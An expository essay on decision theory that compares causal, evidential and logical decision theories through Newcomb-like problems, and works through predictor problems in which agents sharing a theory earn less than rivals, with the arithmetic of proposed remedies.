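# When agents that share a decision theory are exploited by agents that use another

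## Decision theories, linked choices and what it means to be exploited

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from its choices. An agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. Followers of the several rival theories would do the same thing in most everyday choices, but they act differently when someone can predict what an agent will do, or when an agent deals with others that reason exactly as it does. Agents that run the same decision procedure tend to choose alike. This often helps them, since each can expect the others to cooperate if it cooperates itself. In some problems, though, an agent with a different theory, whose choice is not linked to theirs, can earn more than they do because of what they all choose. Much of the thinking about this problem began on the forum LessWrong between 2009 and 2012, and later papers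 took up parts of it.

### One formula, filled in three ways

The main theories share a starting point. The agent attaches a number, a utility, to each possible outcome according to how much it wants that outcome, and weights each number by the outcome's probability. A bet with an even chance of 100 or nothing has an expected utility of 50. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the general form is

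EU(*a*) = sum over all *o* of P(*o*, if the agent does *a*) × U(*o*)

and the agent picks the act with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, trace the disagreement between the theories to the probability term. The agent will perform only one act. It has to imagine the others, and the theories differ over what else it should imagine changing along with the act.

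A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) imagines changing the act and whatever the act would cause, while holding everything else fixed, including predictions already made. In Judea Pearl's notation, the probability is P(*o* | do(*a*)), where "do" means setting the act directly, regardless of what would normally cause it. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability, P(*o* | *a*), and so prefers the act whose performance would be the best news. A follower of a logical decision theory treats its choice as the output of a procedure and imagines that output changing wherever anyone runs or simulates the procedure. The probability is then P(*o* | do(my procedure outputs *a*)).

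Decision theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy examined the agent beforehand and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

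The CDT agent reasons that the opaque box is already full or empty. If *p* is the probability that it is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so the agent takes both. The EDT agent treats its choice as news about the box. If it takes one box, the box is 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. If it takes both, the box is 1% likely to be full, for an expected $11,000, so it takes one. The logical agent gets the same two figures for a different reason. The predictor has a working model of the agent's procedure, so if the procedure outputs "one box", the prediction was almost certainly "one box" as well. With these sums, an EDT agent leaves the $1,000 whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, so the conflict doesn't require a near-perfect predictor.

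EDT seems to do as well as a logical theory in Newcomb's problem, but *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes a case where it does worse. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that one gene makes people both fond of smoking and prone to cancer. The gene is carried by 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and 80% of carriers and 20% of everyone else get cancer. Cancer lowers utility by 100 and smoking raises it by 5. An EDT agent values smoking at −60 and abstaining at −26, so it abstains, even though abstaining cannot change its genes. A CDT agent smokes. A logical agent also smokes, because a gene does not run anybody's decision procedure. Defenders of EDT have developed versions that smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that those versions also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

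None of this is settled. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends taking both boxes against any predictor that people could build today, which would have to rely on statistical patterns in behaviour. But a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. Neal defends taking one box in that case, because an agent that cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation has a *causal* reason to do so.

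### Choices that move together

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Yudkowsky and Soares set an agent against an exact psychological copy of itself, with these payoffs (the agent's first):

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

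The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The copy's cooperation is worth $1 million, like the full box, and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the copy does. So a CDT agent defects, its copy defects for the same reason, and each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because its own cooperation would be excellent evidence that the copy cooperates too. A logical agent cooperates because it treats the two choices as one output that appears in two places.

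Two events can depend on each other with no signal between them. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, imagines Mayan engineers and Song dynasty cartographers who have never heard of each other. Each group builds a calculating device and sets it to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. An observer who has not worked out the product, and who sees an odd third digit on one device, can be confident that the other will show an odd third digit too. Even if the observer knows exactly how both devices work and that both multiply correctly, one display remains evidence about the other as long as the observer does not know the product. Altair, following Yudkowsky, therefore adds the abstract result to the causal graph as a parent of both displays. A logical agent adds its own decision procedure to its causal graph in the same way.

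Choices of this sort are linked choices. Two things can resemble each other without being linked. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the Parisian buyer had picked a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Links can also be partial. In Topper's version of the dilemma, two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. If the opponent's choice matches the agent's own 80% of the time, cooperating averages 5.8 and defecting 5.2, so a logical agent still cooperates, as it would at any rate above 75%.

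Linked agents do not always perform the same act, because a procedure can output a mixed strategy, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a definite act. Two copies that both decide to toss a coin have made the same decision, but their coins may land differently if they are independent. Mixing gains nothing in Topper's dilemma. If both copies cooperate with probability *q*, each averages 4 + 3*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. Mixing does help if an experimenter pays two copies 10 each only when they press *different* buttons out of two. If the copies make a definite choice, both press the same button and earn nothing, but if each independently picks a button with even odds, each earns 5 on average.

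### Acts and policies

Three logical decision theories recur in this literature. One is timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky (2009) proposed in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Under TDT, an agent should choose as if it set the result of the computation it embodies, in every copy and simulation. The agent takes its observations as given and then chooses an act.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) came from Wei Dai, whose *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) starts from the point that when an agent chooses its output, it also fixes what every other program receives from calling the same procedure or a logically equivalent one. As *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) summarizes it, a UDT agent first finds the best complete policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, and then performs the act that the policy assigns to what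 it has seen. When choosing the policy, the agent still considers the possibilities that its observations rule out.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which it matters whether an agent chooses separately for each observation or chooses one policy for all of them. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays only if the agent would have chosen the same sum had the coin landed the other way. An agent that chooses separately for each observation, as in Dai's first version of the theory, can end up choosing $10 if it expects that it would choose $10 in the other case, while an agent that chooses a policy for both cases takes $20.

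Functional decision theory (FDT) is the most recent of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares write its formulas for single acts, though they prefer a version that ranges over policies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes FDT as CDT altered so that the agent chooses a rule instead of an act and counts the rule's logical consequences as well as its physical ones. The difference between choosing acts and choosing policies matters when copies see different things, or when one agent might have seen something else. If every copy sees the same thing and chooses once, a policy is an act or a mix of acts, and followers of TDT, UDT and FDT choose alike. Most problems about exploitation are of this kind, so the three theories can usually go under one name.

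### Four things that losing can mean

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) criticizes both sides of the Newcomb debate because writers often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander measures a theory by the average utility that would result if a whole population followed it. By this measure, which theory does better in Newcomb's problem depends on how much the theory itself affects the prediction. The CDT population ends up richer if switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a "two boxes" prediction by less than the ratio of the smaller sum to the larger, here 0.1 percentage points, and the EDT population ends up richer if the increase is greater. The measure is clear, but it doesn't capture one group profiting at another's expense, because everyone in the population follows the same theory.

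An agent could be called exploited in four different senses. It may earn less than a rival in the same problem. It may earn less than it could have earned by choosing differently. It may be worse off with the rival present than it would be among agents of its own type. Or its type may shrink as a share of a population in which high earners multiply.

Dai used simple payoffs in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose half of a large population follows a logical theory and half follows CDT, and agents are paired at random without knowing whom they face. The CDT agents defect. The logical agents choose as a group. If they all cooperate, they average 2.5. If they all defect, everybody gets 1, and any mix gives them an average in between. So they cooperate,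 and the CDT agents average 3.5.

The logical agents earn less than their rivals, and less than the 5 they would get among their own kind. If each group grows in proportion to its earnings, the logical agents' share of the population falls from a half to about 42% in one generation. Yet they could not have earned more by choosing differently.

A causal decision theorist would dispute the last point, because a single logical agent that switched to defecting would collect 3.5 if everyone else's choice stayed fixed. The reply is that no logical agent can switch alone, because the reasoning that changes one agent's choice would change the others' too. So what an agent "could have earned" depends on what it should imagine changing, which was the original disagreement, and the answer depends on whether the agents' choices really are linked.

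Two CDT copies playing this dilemma get 1 each. Neither does worse than the other, but by the logical theorist's reckoning both could have had 5. A CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem alongside logical agents earns far less than they do, but they don't reduce its earnings, because the predictor fills each agent's box separately. If agents in the mixed population meet their own type nine times in ten, a logical agent still gets 0 to a CDT agent's 6 whenever the two meet. But logical agents earn 4.5 on average to the CDT agents' 1.5, and their share rises from half to 75%.

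An agent is *exploited* if it earns less than its rivals and their advantage depends on what it chooses. By this definition, the logical agents in the randomly paired population are exploited, because the gap in earnings would close if they all defected, but the CDT agent in the Newcomb queue is not. The first case is awkward because the exploited agents are already making the best choice open to them, at least by their own theory.

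A low income does not prove that an agent chose badly. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) holds that taking both boxes is rational in a version of Newcomb's problem where both are transparent, even though most who do so leave with $1,000 and most who take only one leave with $1 million. A contest is fair if its payoffs depend on what an agent chooses or would choose and not on the algorithm behind the choice, but there is a dispute over which contests meet this standard.

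### Working out who exploits whom

The same steps apply whether the opponent is a predictor or another player.

1. State the game and who knows what. Knowledge can reverse a choice: the logical agents above cooperate with strangers, but an FDT agent that knows it faces a CDT agent defects, as Topper points out, because nothing links the two choices.
2. Find what the followers of each theory choose, mixed strategies included. For a logical theory, score each option as if every member of the group took it. For CDT, find the best reply to fixed expectations about everyone else.
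3. Score each type, averaging over the opponents or predictions it will meet.
4. Check which sense of losing applies. Changing the group's choice on paper and scoring again will show whether the rivals' advantage depends on it.
5. Look for a remedy, and score it with the whole group using it. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in replying to Dai. An agent that deliberately adds noise to its reasoning, hoping to break away from its group, does so for a reason, and the other members have the same reason to try it.

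## How a predictor can make a shared decision theory costly

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examines the agent who is about to choose. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a LessWrong post by drnickbone, changes this detail. Its predictor simulates a follower of timeless decision theory (TDT) and arranges the boxes according to what the simulated agent does, regardless of who then chooses. This produces two problems in which TDT agents earn less than everyone else, even though they make the best choice their theory can find.

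### Problem 1: boxes filled for a simulated agent

Omega, LessWrong writers' name for a predictor that always tells the truth, offers the usual two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Omega announces that it has already simulated this same problem with a TDT agent choosing. It put $1 million in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left box B empty if the agent took both. Omega doesn't reveal which happened.

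A TDT agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that the simulated agent also ran, on the same problem. If the procedure outputs "both boxes", the simulated agent took both, so box B is empty and the real agent gets $1,000. If it outputs "only box B", the real agent gets $1,000,000. The TDT agent therefore takes only box B. Choosing at random would not improve on this. If the real and simulated agents each independently take only box B with probability *q*, box B is full with probability *q*, and the real agent averages $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 1.

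A CDT agent takes both boxes, as it does in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. In this problem, the predictor looked at a TDT agent instead of the CDT agent. The TDT agent took only box B, so box B is full and the CDT agent collects $1,001,000.

An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but both boxes here. It can follow the TDT agent's reasoning and conclude that box B is full. Since it isn't a TDT agent, its own choice is no further evidence about what the box contains. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than taking only box B.

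Neal uses a similar case to support taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In Neal's "impersonal" version, the predictor makes a single prediction that applies to every participant, so nobody's own traits affect what is in the box. CDT and EDT agents are in much the same position in Problem 1, but a TDT agent might be the simulated agent, in which case its choice determines what goes into the box. A commenter on drnickbone's post said the whole difference arises because every agent except the TDT agent knows it isn't in the simulation, and that the TDT agent lacks this knowledge because of what it is, regardless of what it decides.

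With the usual amounts, the TDT agent earns only about 0.1% less than its rivals. But drnickbone points out that box A could hold anything up to $1 million, so the rivals could earn almost twice as much. This counts as exploitation because the million that the rivals collect is available only because TDT agents don't take box A.

drnickbone considers Problem 1 at least as fair as Newcomb's problem, since anyone who takes the same boxes leaves with the same money. An openly unfair predictor would leave box B empty whenever it detected a TDT agent in the room. Some commenters thought Problem 1 was unfair too, and a good deal hangs on this, because Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote that they had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

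### What the simulated agent knows

If Omega always tells the truth, it should also tell the simulated agent the truth. But Omega announces that it has already run a simulation, so the simulated agent would need a simulated predecessor, and so on without end. Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* found wordings that avoid this regress. Omega can warn every agent that it may be in a simulation, or announce that the boxes hold whatever they would hold if it had given the problem to a TDT agent. Omega doesn't have to put money in the simulated boxes, because it can stop the simulation once the agent has chosen.

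The TDT agent gets less money because it can't tell whether it is the simulated agent or the real one. If it could tell, and the simulated agent wanted the real one to have the money, it would take only box B when simulated and both boxes when real, and it would collect $1,001,000 like everyone else. One commenter argued that TDT still wins more in total, because the real and simulated agents win $1 million each, while a single CDT agent wins $1,001,000. That would be true only if Omega paid simulated agents, which the problem doesn't require.

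*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a later LessWrong post defending FDT, discusses a case in which the loss depends on misleading the simulated agent. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a predictor lets the agent take $1,000 and adds $1 million only if the agent would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the simulated agents believe they face the ordinary problem, FDT agents earn $1,000 and CDT agents earn $1,001,000. If FDT agents know that their choice in an apparent Newcomb's problem will decide the payout in Newcomb's Revenge, they take both boxes in the apparent problem and also earn $1,001,000. Problem 1 needs no deception, because the real TDT agent earns less than its rivals even when it and the simulated agent know everything about the set-up except which of them they are.

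A TDT agent could escape this problem by proving that it isn't the simulated agent. A commenter on drnickbone's post imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, whose source code is identical except for a note of the program's name. Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice has to take one box because it can find no difference between itself and the simulated program. Bob can tell from its name that it wasn't simulated, so it takes both boxes, confident that this won't change Alice's choice, and collects $1,001,000. The commenter thought that Alice and Bob could still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would see a program like itself with a different name, so they would face the same problem and make the same choice.

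Omega can block this escape by keeping the code secret. If it reveals only that it drew the simulated agent at random from a range of TDT programs, neither Alice nor Bob can rule out being the one it drew. Even if Omega publishes the code, the program it simulated still earns less than the others, so every variant of TDT has a version of Problem 1 in which it does worst.

### When the simulated agent may follow either theory

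So far TDT agents have lost to rivals only when Omega chose to simulate TDT. A variant in the comments on *Problematic Problems for TDT* treats the two theories alike. Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. As before, box B holds $1 million if the simulated agent took only box B.

If TDT agents take only box B, it is full whenever Omega simulated one of them, and they average $500,000. If they take both boxes, box B is always empty and they get $1,000. So they take one box. CDT agents take both and average $501,000, made up of $500,000 from box B and a certain $1,000 from box A. (The commenter gives them $500,500, which counts box A only half the time.)

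Another commenter compared all four combinations of choices. With the sums worked out exactly, the average earnings are as follows, with the TDT agents' first:

| | CDT agents take one box | CDT agents take both |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agents take one box | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| TDT agents take both | $501,000 / $500,000 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

Whatever the other group does, each group earns $499,000 more per member by taking one box, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each player gains by defecting. The CDT agents finish $1,000 ahead, but by a logical theorist's reckoning they have each given up $499,000 to do so. They have also cost each TDT agent $500,000, while in the original Problem 1 the rivals' choices cost the TDT agents nothing.

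A causal decision theorist would say that the CDT agents have given up nothing, because the contents of the box were fixed. But in this variant a CDT agent might be in the simulation too. If Neal is right that an agent who might be simulated has a causal reason to take one box, CDT agents should take one box here, provided they can't tell whether they are simulated or real and want the real participant to have the money. Box B would then always be full, and everyone would get $1 million.

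Suppose, though, that CDT agents keep taking both boxes, and let *t* be the chance that Omega simulates a TDT agent instead of a CDT agent. TDT agents average $1,000,000 × *t* if they take one box and $1,000 if they take both, so they do better with one box when

*t* > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 1/1000.

Above this threshold, CDT agents average $1,000,000 × *t* + $1,000, which is always $1,000 more than TDT agents average. This difference matters more as *t* gets smaller. When *t* is 1%, TDT agents average $10,000 and CDT agents $11,000. When it is 0.2%, they average $2,000 and $3,000. Just above the threshold, CDT agents earn almost twice as much as TDT agents. Below it, TDT agents take both boxes as well, and everyone gets $1,000. The threshold stays the same if Omega sometimes simulates other kinds of agent that take one box, because this adds the same amount to either choice.

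### Taking both boxes to deny rivals their lead

TDT agents can stop their rivals from outscoring them in the original Problem 1. If they take both boxes, the simulated agent does too, so box B is empty and everyone gets $1,000. The argument for doing this is evolutionary. If agents that earn more multiply faster, a theory that lets its rivals earn more will eventually die out.

With the original sums, taking both boxes is a very bad bargain for TDT agents. Each gives up $999,000 to reduce a CDT agent's earnings from $1,001,000 to $1,000. Suppose that half of a population follows each theory and that each group grows in proportion to its earnings. If TDT agents keep taking one box, their share falls from 50% to 49.975% in one generation, and CDT agents need nearly 700 generations to outnumber TDT agents two to one.

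The cost of this defence depends on what is in box A:

| Box A holds | TDT agents take one box (TDT / rivals) | TDT agents take both (everyone) | Cost to a TDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $999,999 | $1,000,000 / $1,999,999 | $999,999 | $1 |

In the last row, a TDT agent can give up $1 to take $1 million away from a rival. An agent that cared at all about its rank, or about how many agents of its type there will be, would probably do it. But then the sums of money no longer measure what the agent wants. If TDT agents value rank highly enough, they will take both boxes while still following TDT. If they want only money for themselves, they have no reason to give up even $1 to reduce a rival's lead.

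Squark (2015), in *Identity and quining in UDT*, recommends taking both boxes because the correct decision theory should be a program that its designer could not improve on by building another, not because doing so holds rivals back. Squark restates Problem 1 for updateless decision theory and considers a designer deciding which program to build. Squark calls the correct decision theory XDT, whatever it turns out to be, and supposes that Omega fills the boxes by simulating XDT, regardless of what the designer builds. If XDT takes one box, box B is full, and the designer would do better to build a program that takes both. If XDT takes both, box B is empty, and no program can earn more than the $1,000 that XDT earns. XDT therefore meets the standard only if it takes both boxes.

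A commenter, Manfred, objected that an XDT agent in this situation can get $1 million by taking one box, which is more than $1,000. The objection looks right for anyone who wants money. Squark's test compares XDT with other programs after XDT's behaviour has determined what is in the boxes, so a theory can pass if its behaviour leaves little for any program to win.

A TDT agent would not gain by rewriting itself as a CDT agent either, if the simulated agent can do the same. As a commenter on drnickbone's post pointed out, the simulated agent would then also rewrite itself and take both boxes, so the real agent would get $1,000. The change helps only if the real agent can make it and the simulated agent can't.

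### Problem 2: the box the group is least likely to take

In drnickbone's second problem, Omega offers ten numbered boxes, one of which holds $1 million, and the agent may take only one. Omega has already simulated a TDT agent on this problem many times and put the money in the box that the simulated agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, Omega chose the one with the lowest number.

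Suppose that a TDT agent chooses among the ten boxes at random, with a fixed probability for each. The simulated agent has the same probabilities, so the money goes into the box with the smallest one, and the real agent finds it with that probability. Because the ten probabilities add up to 1, the smallest is at most 1/10, and it equals 1/10 only when all ten are the same. The TDT agent therefore does best by taking each box with equal probability, which wins 10% of the time and is worth $100,000 on average.

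| What TDT agents do | Where the money goes | TDT agent's chance | Chance for a rival who works this out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take box 1 | Box 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Take box 1 or box 2 with even odds | Box 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Take boxes 1 to 9 with 11% each, box 10 with 1% | Box 10 | 1% | 100% |
| Take every box with 10% | Box 1 | 10% | 100% |

A CDT or EDT agent can work out that TDT agents randomise equally, so all ten boxes tie and the money is in box 1. It takes box 1 and is certain to win. The TDT agent can work this out too, but it can't profit, because if it took box 1, so would the simulated agent, and the money would be in box 2. If it switched to box 2, the money would be back in box 1.

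With *n* boxes, the TDT agent's chance of winning falls to 1/*n*, while its rival always wins. The TDT agent averages $10,000 with a hundred boxes and $1,000 with a thousand, against $1 million for the rival. TDT agents could deny rivals the prize in Problem 1, but they can't here, because the money is in one of the boxes whatever probabilities they use to choose, and a rival who can work out those probabilities knows which box it is.

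Omega could set the same trap for any other theory by simulating its followers instead. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a version without simulation. The agent chooses between a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, which is empty if a given theory permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. If the theory permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If it permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing and everyone else can have $1,000. If it permits either box, the opaque one is empty, and a follower who sometimes takes it averages less than $1,000. Whoever sets this up only has to work out what the theory recommends, not predict what the agent will choose.

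Skalse considers the reply that the theory is still right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would otherwise get nothing. TDT agents can give the same defense in both of drnickbone's problems. Skalse finds the reply plausible but awkward, because someone who follows another theory and takes the opaque box for $2,000 doesn't seem to choose wrongly either. The right choice would then have to depend on which theory the chooser follows.

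Randomising is normally a good defence against being outguessed. Suppose Omega simulates an agent once and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated agent didn't take. An agent that picks at random wins half the time, and no rival can do better, because nobody knows which box the simulated agent picked. In Problem 2, Omega looks at the probabilities themselves, and its tie-break rule lets anyone work out where the money is when all ten probabilities are equal. If Omega broke ties at random, or by a clock that nobody else could see, rivals would have the same 10% chance as TDT agents.

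Omega also has to recognise an exact tie. It might prove that the probabilities are equal by analysing the program, but commenters on drnickbone's post noted that this could be hard if the program keeps using earlier random bits to decide whether to draw more. Or it could run the simulation a billion times and count. Chance would make the counts slightly unequal, and if Omega picked the box with the lowest count, the money would be equally likely to be in any box and the rivals would lose their advantage. One commenter suggested that Omega should treat the counts as equal if chance could explain the differences. This puts the money back in box 1, but after a billion runs the typical sampling error in each frequency is about 0.001 percentage points. TDT agents could therefore take box 1 more often than the others by about that much without Omega noticing, and win slightly more than 10% of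 the time.

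## Whether equal randomisation protects the group

A TDT agent that faces ten boxes might do better than 10% if it differs slightly from the agent that Omega simulated. A collective version of the problem removes this possibility. Omega simulates a great many randomly drawn TDT programs and puts the $1 million in the box that they are collectively least likely to take, using the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The average that Omega measures therefore includes any quirks that some TDT agents have.

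### The most the group can win

Call the TDT agents members. Suppose that members of type *i* make up a share *w*(*i*) of the group and take box *k* with probability *p*(*i*, *k*). The group's average probability of taking box *k* is

*q*(*k*) = sum over all *i* of *w*(*i*) × *p*(*i*, *k*)

Omega puts the prize in the box with the smallest *q*, box *m*. A random member of the group takes box *m* with probability *q*(*m*), so the average member's chance of winning is the smallest of the ten *q*s. As with a single agent's probabilities, the smallest can't exceed 1/10, and it reaches 1/10 only when all ten are equal. With *n* boxes the limit is 1/*n*.

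The limit holds however the members divide the boxes. Suppose ten subgroups of equal size each always take a different box. The boxes tie, so the prize always goes into box 1 and only the subgroup that takes that box wins. Averaged over all members, the chance of winning is still 10%. If every member instead randomises equally among the boxes, each has a 10% chance. The subgroups offer more certainty to a group that shares its winnings. If one member of each subgroup plays, exactly one of the ten wins, whereas ten members who randomise independently have a 35% chance of winning nothing.

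Members can't gain by secretly abandoning equal randomisation either. If all ten boxes tie and a few linked members start taking box 1 every time, box 1 becomes slightly more popular than the others and the prize moves to box 2.

The proof assumes that the members who play are a fair sample of those Omega simulates and have the same information. Suppose instead that only 5% of the programs in the sample will really play, and that each program knows whether it is one of them. The real players can all take box 1 while the other 95% spread themselves evenly over boxes 2 to 10. Box 1 is then chosen with an average probability of 5%, and every other box with about 10.6%, so the prize is in box 1 and every real player wins. This works as long as the real players make up no more than a tenth of the sample. The average chance of winning across the whole sample is still below 10%, but the programs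 that lose are only simulated.

### Why rivals still win

A rival who can work out the *q*s still wins every time, as in the single-agent problem, so the gap in win rates between rivals and members is 1 minus the smallest *q*. Equal randomisation makes this gap as small as any choice of *q*s can, but it is still 90 percentage points.

When all ten *q*s are equal, the rival's advantage depends on the public tie-break rule. If Omega broke the tie with a secret random draw instead, the rival's chance would again fall to the members' 10%. This would hold even if Omega announced the draw, as long as nobody saw the result.

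A secret draw helps only to the extent that boxes tie for least popular. If the members take each of five boxes 8% of the time and each of the other five 12% of the time, the prize is in one of the first five. Members then win 8% of the time, and a rival who picks any of those five wins 20% of the time. If a single box is even slightly less popular than the rest, the rival again wins every time.

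Game theorists have studied the same weak point in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and replies. If the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower may have several equally good replies. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call the leader's best commitment unstable if one of those replies would leave the leader worse off. They prove that when both players' payoffs are drawn at random, the best commitment is, with probability one, either a stable definite act or an unstable mixed strategy.

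The ten-box problem is an exception. The group is the leader, Omega is the follower, and whatever Omega gains by hiding the prize, the group loses. Bulinski and colleagues note that the commitment is always stable in such zero-sum games, so members get their 10% however Omega breaks ties. But the two-player result doesn't protect the group from a third party, such as the rival, who profits from the tie-break without taking part in the contest. If members care about their lead over rivals as well as their own winnings, the tie-break matters to them.

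Omega could leave TDT out of its announcement and say that it sampled agents of every kind, in the proportions it expects in the future, and put the prize in the box they were least likely to take. If TDT agents are going to dominate, nearly all of the sample will be TDT agents, and the problem looks much as before. But the 1/*n* limit now applies to the whole sample, including rivals. If rivals make up half of it, they can win at most 20% of the time, and only if the members win nothing. And if the members randomise exactly equally, a few rivals in the sample who all take box 1 are enough to break the tie, so Omega puts the prize in box 2. A rival can be certain of the money only if Omega leaves rivals out of the sample or overlooks the small difference they make.

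### Favourite numbers

The limit doesn't apply to the group if Omega simulates only one program and fills the boxes according to that program's probabilities. The prize then depends on which program Omega chose, and members can take advantage of this if Omega doesn't reveal its choice.

A comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT* suggested that each agent should have a favourite number, 1 or 2, and always take that box. Another comment proposed the same idea, using a random bit added to each agent's source code in advance. An agent can also compute its favourite number by running its source code through a hash function such as SHA-256, which always turns the same text into the same random-looking string of bits. The agent then adds 1 to the first bit to get 1 or 2.

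Suppose Omega simulates a program that favours box 1. The program always takes that box, so the other nine tie at zero probability of being taken, and the prize goes into box 2. If the program favours box 2, the prize goes into box 1. A member therefore wins whenever its favourite differs from the simulated program's. If half the programs favour box 1 and half favour box 2, this happens 50% of the time. A rival that knows the scheme can narrow the prize down to those two boxes but can only guess between them, so it also wins 50% of the time.

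Rivals have an advantage unless the favourites are evenly divided. If a share *a* of programs have favourite 1, members win with average probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), and a rival wins with probability *a* or 1 − *a*, whichever is larger. With a 60–40 split, members win 48% of the time and rivals 60%.

The members' favourite boxes also have to be fixed before Omega makes its copy. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* objected that the prize would be in box 3. This is right if Omega simulates a program that has no favourite yet, and the program settles on box 1 in half of the runs and box 2 in the other half. Boxes 3 to 10 are then tied at zero picks, so the prize goes in box 3, where no member ever looks.

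The same thing happens in the collective version, where half of the sampled members take box 1 and half take box 2. Members win nothing and rivals win every time, so favourite numbers are worse than equal randomisation there. If the announcement left it unclear whether Omega had simulated one program or many, members who wanted money should use favourites as long as the chance of "many" was below 80%. At 80%, favourites would win half the time in the remaining 20% of cases, or 10% overall, the same as equal randomisation.

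Making the choice depend on each agent's code wouldn't help against every problem-setter. Skalse notes that if a theory gives different advice to agents with different priors, one can construct the two-box counterexample for agents with one particular prior. Someone could also construct it for agents whose code has a particular hash.

### Checking for a match

If Omega shows whoever plays for real the code of the program it simulated, favourite numbers are useless, because a rival can compute the program's favourite. But if Omega also shows the simulated program its own code, members can randomise equally when the code shown is their own and take box 1 when it isn't.

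The simulated program reads its own code, so it randomises equally, all ten boxes tie, and the prize is in box 1. A member with any other code takes box 1 and wins, while a member identical to the simulated program still has only a 10% chance. If the group contains *N* equally common programs, the average member wins with probability 1 − 0.9/*N*, compared with 1 for rivals. The average member's chance is therefore 55% for two programs, 91% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

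For this purpose "code" has to include everything that could affect the choice, such as the agent's memories, its preferences, the theorems it has proved so far and any limits on its computing time or storage. So two agents that run the same software but have different memories count as different. An agent also needs to know its own code to make the comparison. If Omega doesn't supply the code, the agent can in principle reconstruct it by the method used in a quine, a program that prints its own source.

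Whether the rule works depends on what Omega shows the simulated program. If Omega shows it code other than its own, the simulated program finds no match and takes box 1, so the prize goes into box 2. A real member also finds no match, takes box 1 and gets nothing. When there are many programs, this changes the rule from winning almost every time to losing almost every time.

### Unlucky numbers

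Members can cope with this variant too. Omega draws program A at random, then draws program B from the same group. It works out what A would do if told that Omega had simulated B, and puts the prize in the box that A is least likely to take. Then it tells the real player that it simulated A.

Favourite numbers already help somewhat. If a member's favourite differs from that of the program shown, the member takes its favourite box. Otherwise it randomises almost equally, with a slight preference for its favourite. A program never makes its own favourite the least likely box, so the prize is always in whichever of boxes 1 and 2 isn't A's favourite. A member with the other favourite is certain to win, and one with the same favourite has about a 10% chance, for an average of 55%.

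Unlucky numbers do better because they divide the group into ten classes instead of two. Each program uses a hash of its code to pick an unlucky number from 1 to 10 and takes the box with that number less often than any other, whatever code Omega shows it. The prize is then always in A's unlucky box, so anyone who can read A's code can find it.

Nine times out of ten, the real player's unlucky number differs from A's. It takes A's unlucky box with probability 1 − ε, where ε is some tiny number. It never takes its own unlucky box, and it spreads the remaining ε over the other eight so that its own stays strictly the least likely. In the other tenth of cases, the player and A have the same unlucky number. The player would like to take that box, but it has to keep it the least likely, so it takes it with probability 1/10 − ε and the others slightly more often. The chance of winning is

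0.9 × (1 − ε) + 0.1 × (0.1 − ε) = 0.91 − ε

or about 91%. With *n* boxes and *n* unlucky numbers, it is about 1 − 1/*n* + 1/*n*², so adding boxes now *helps* the members. With a hundred boxes they win 99% of the time, against 1% if they randomise equally.

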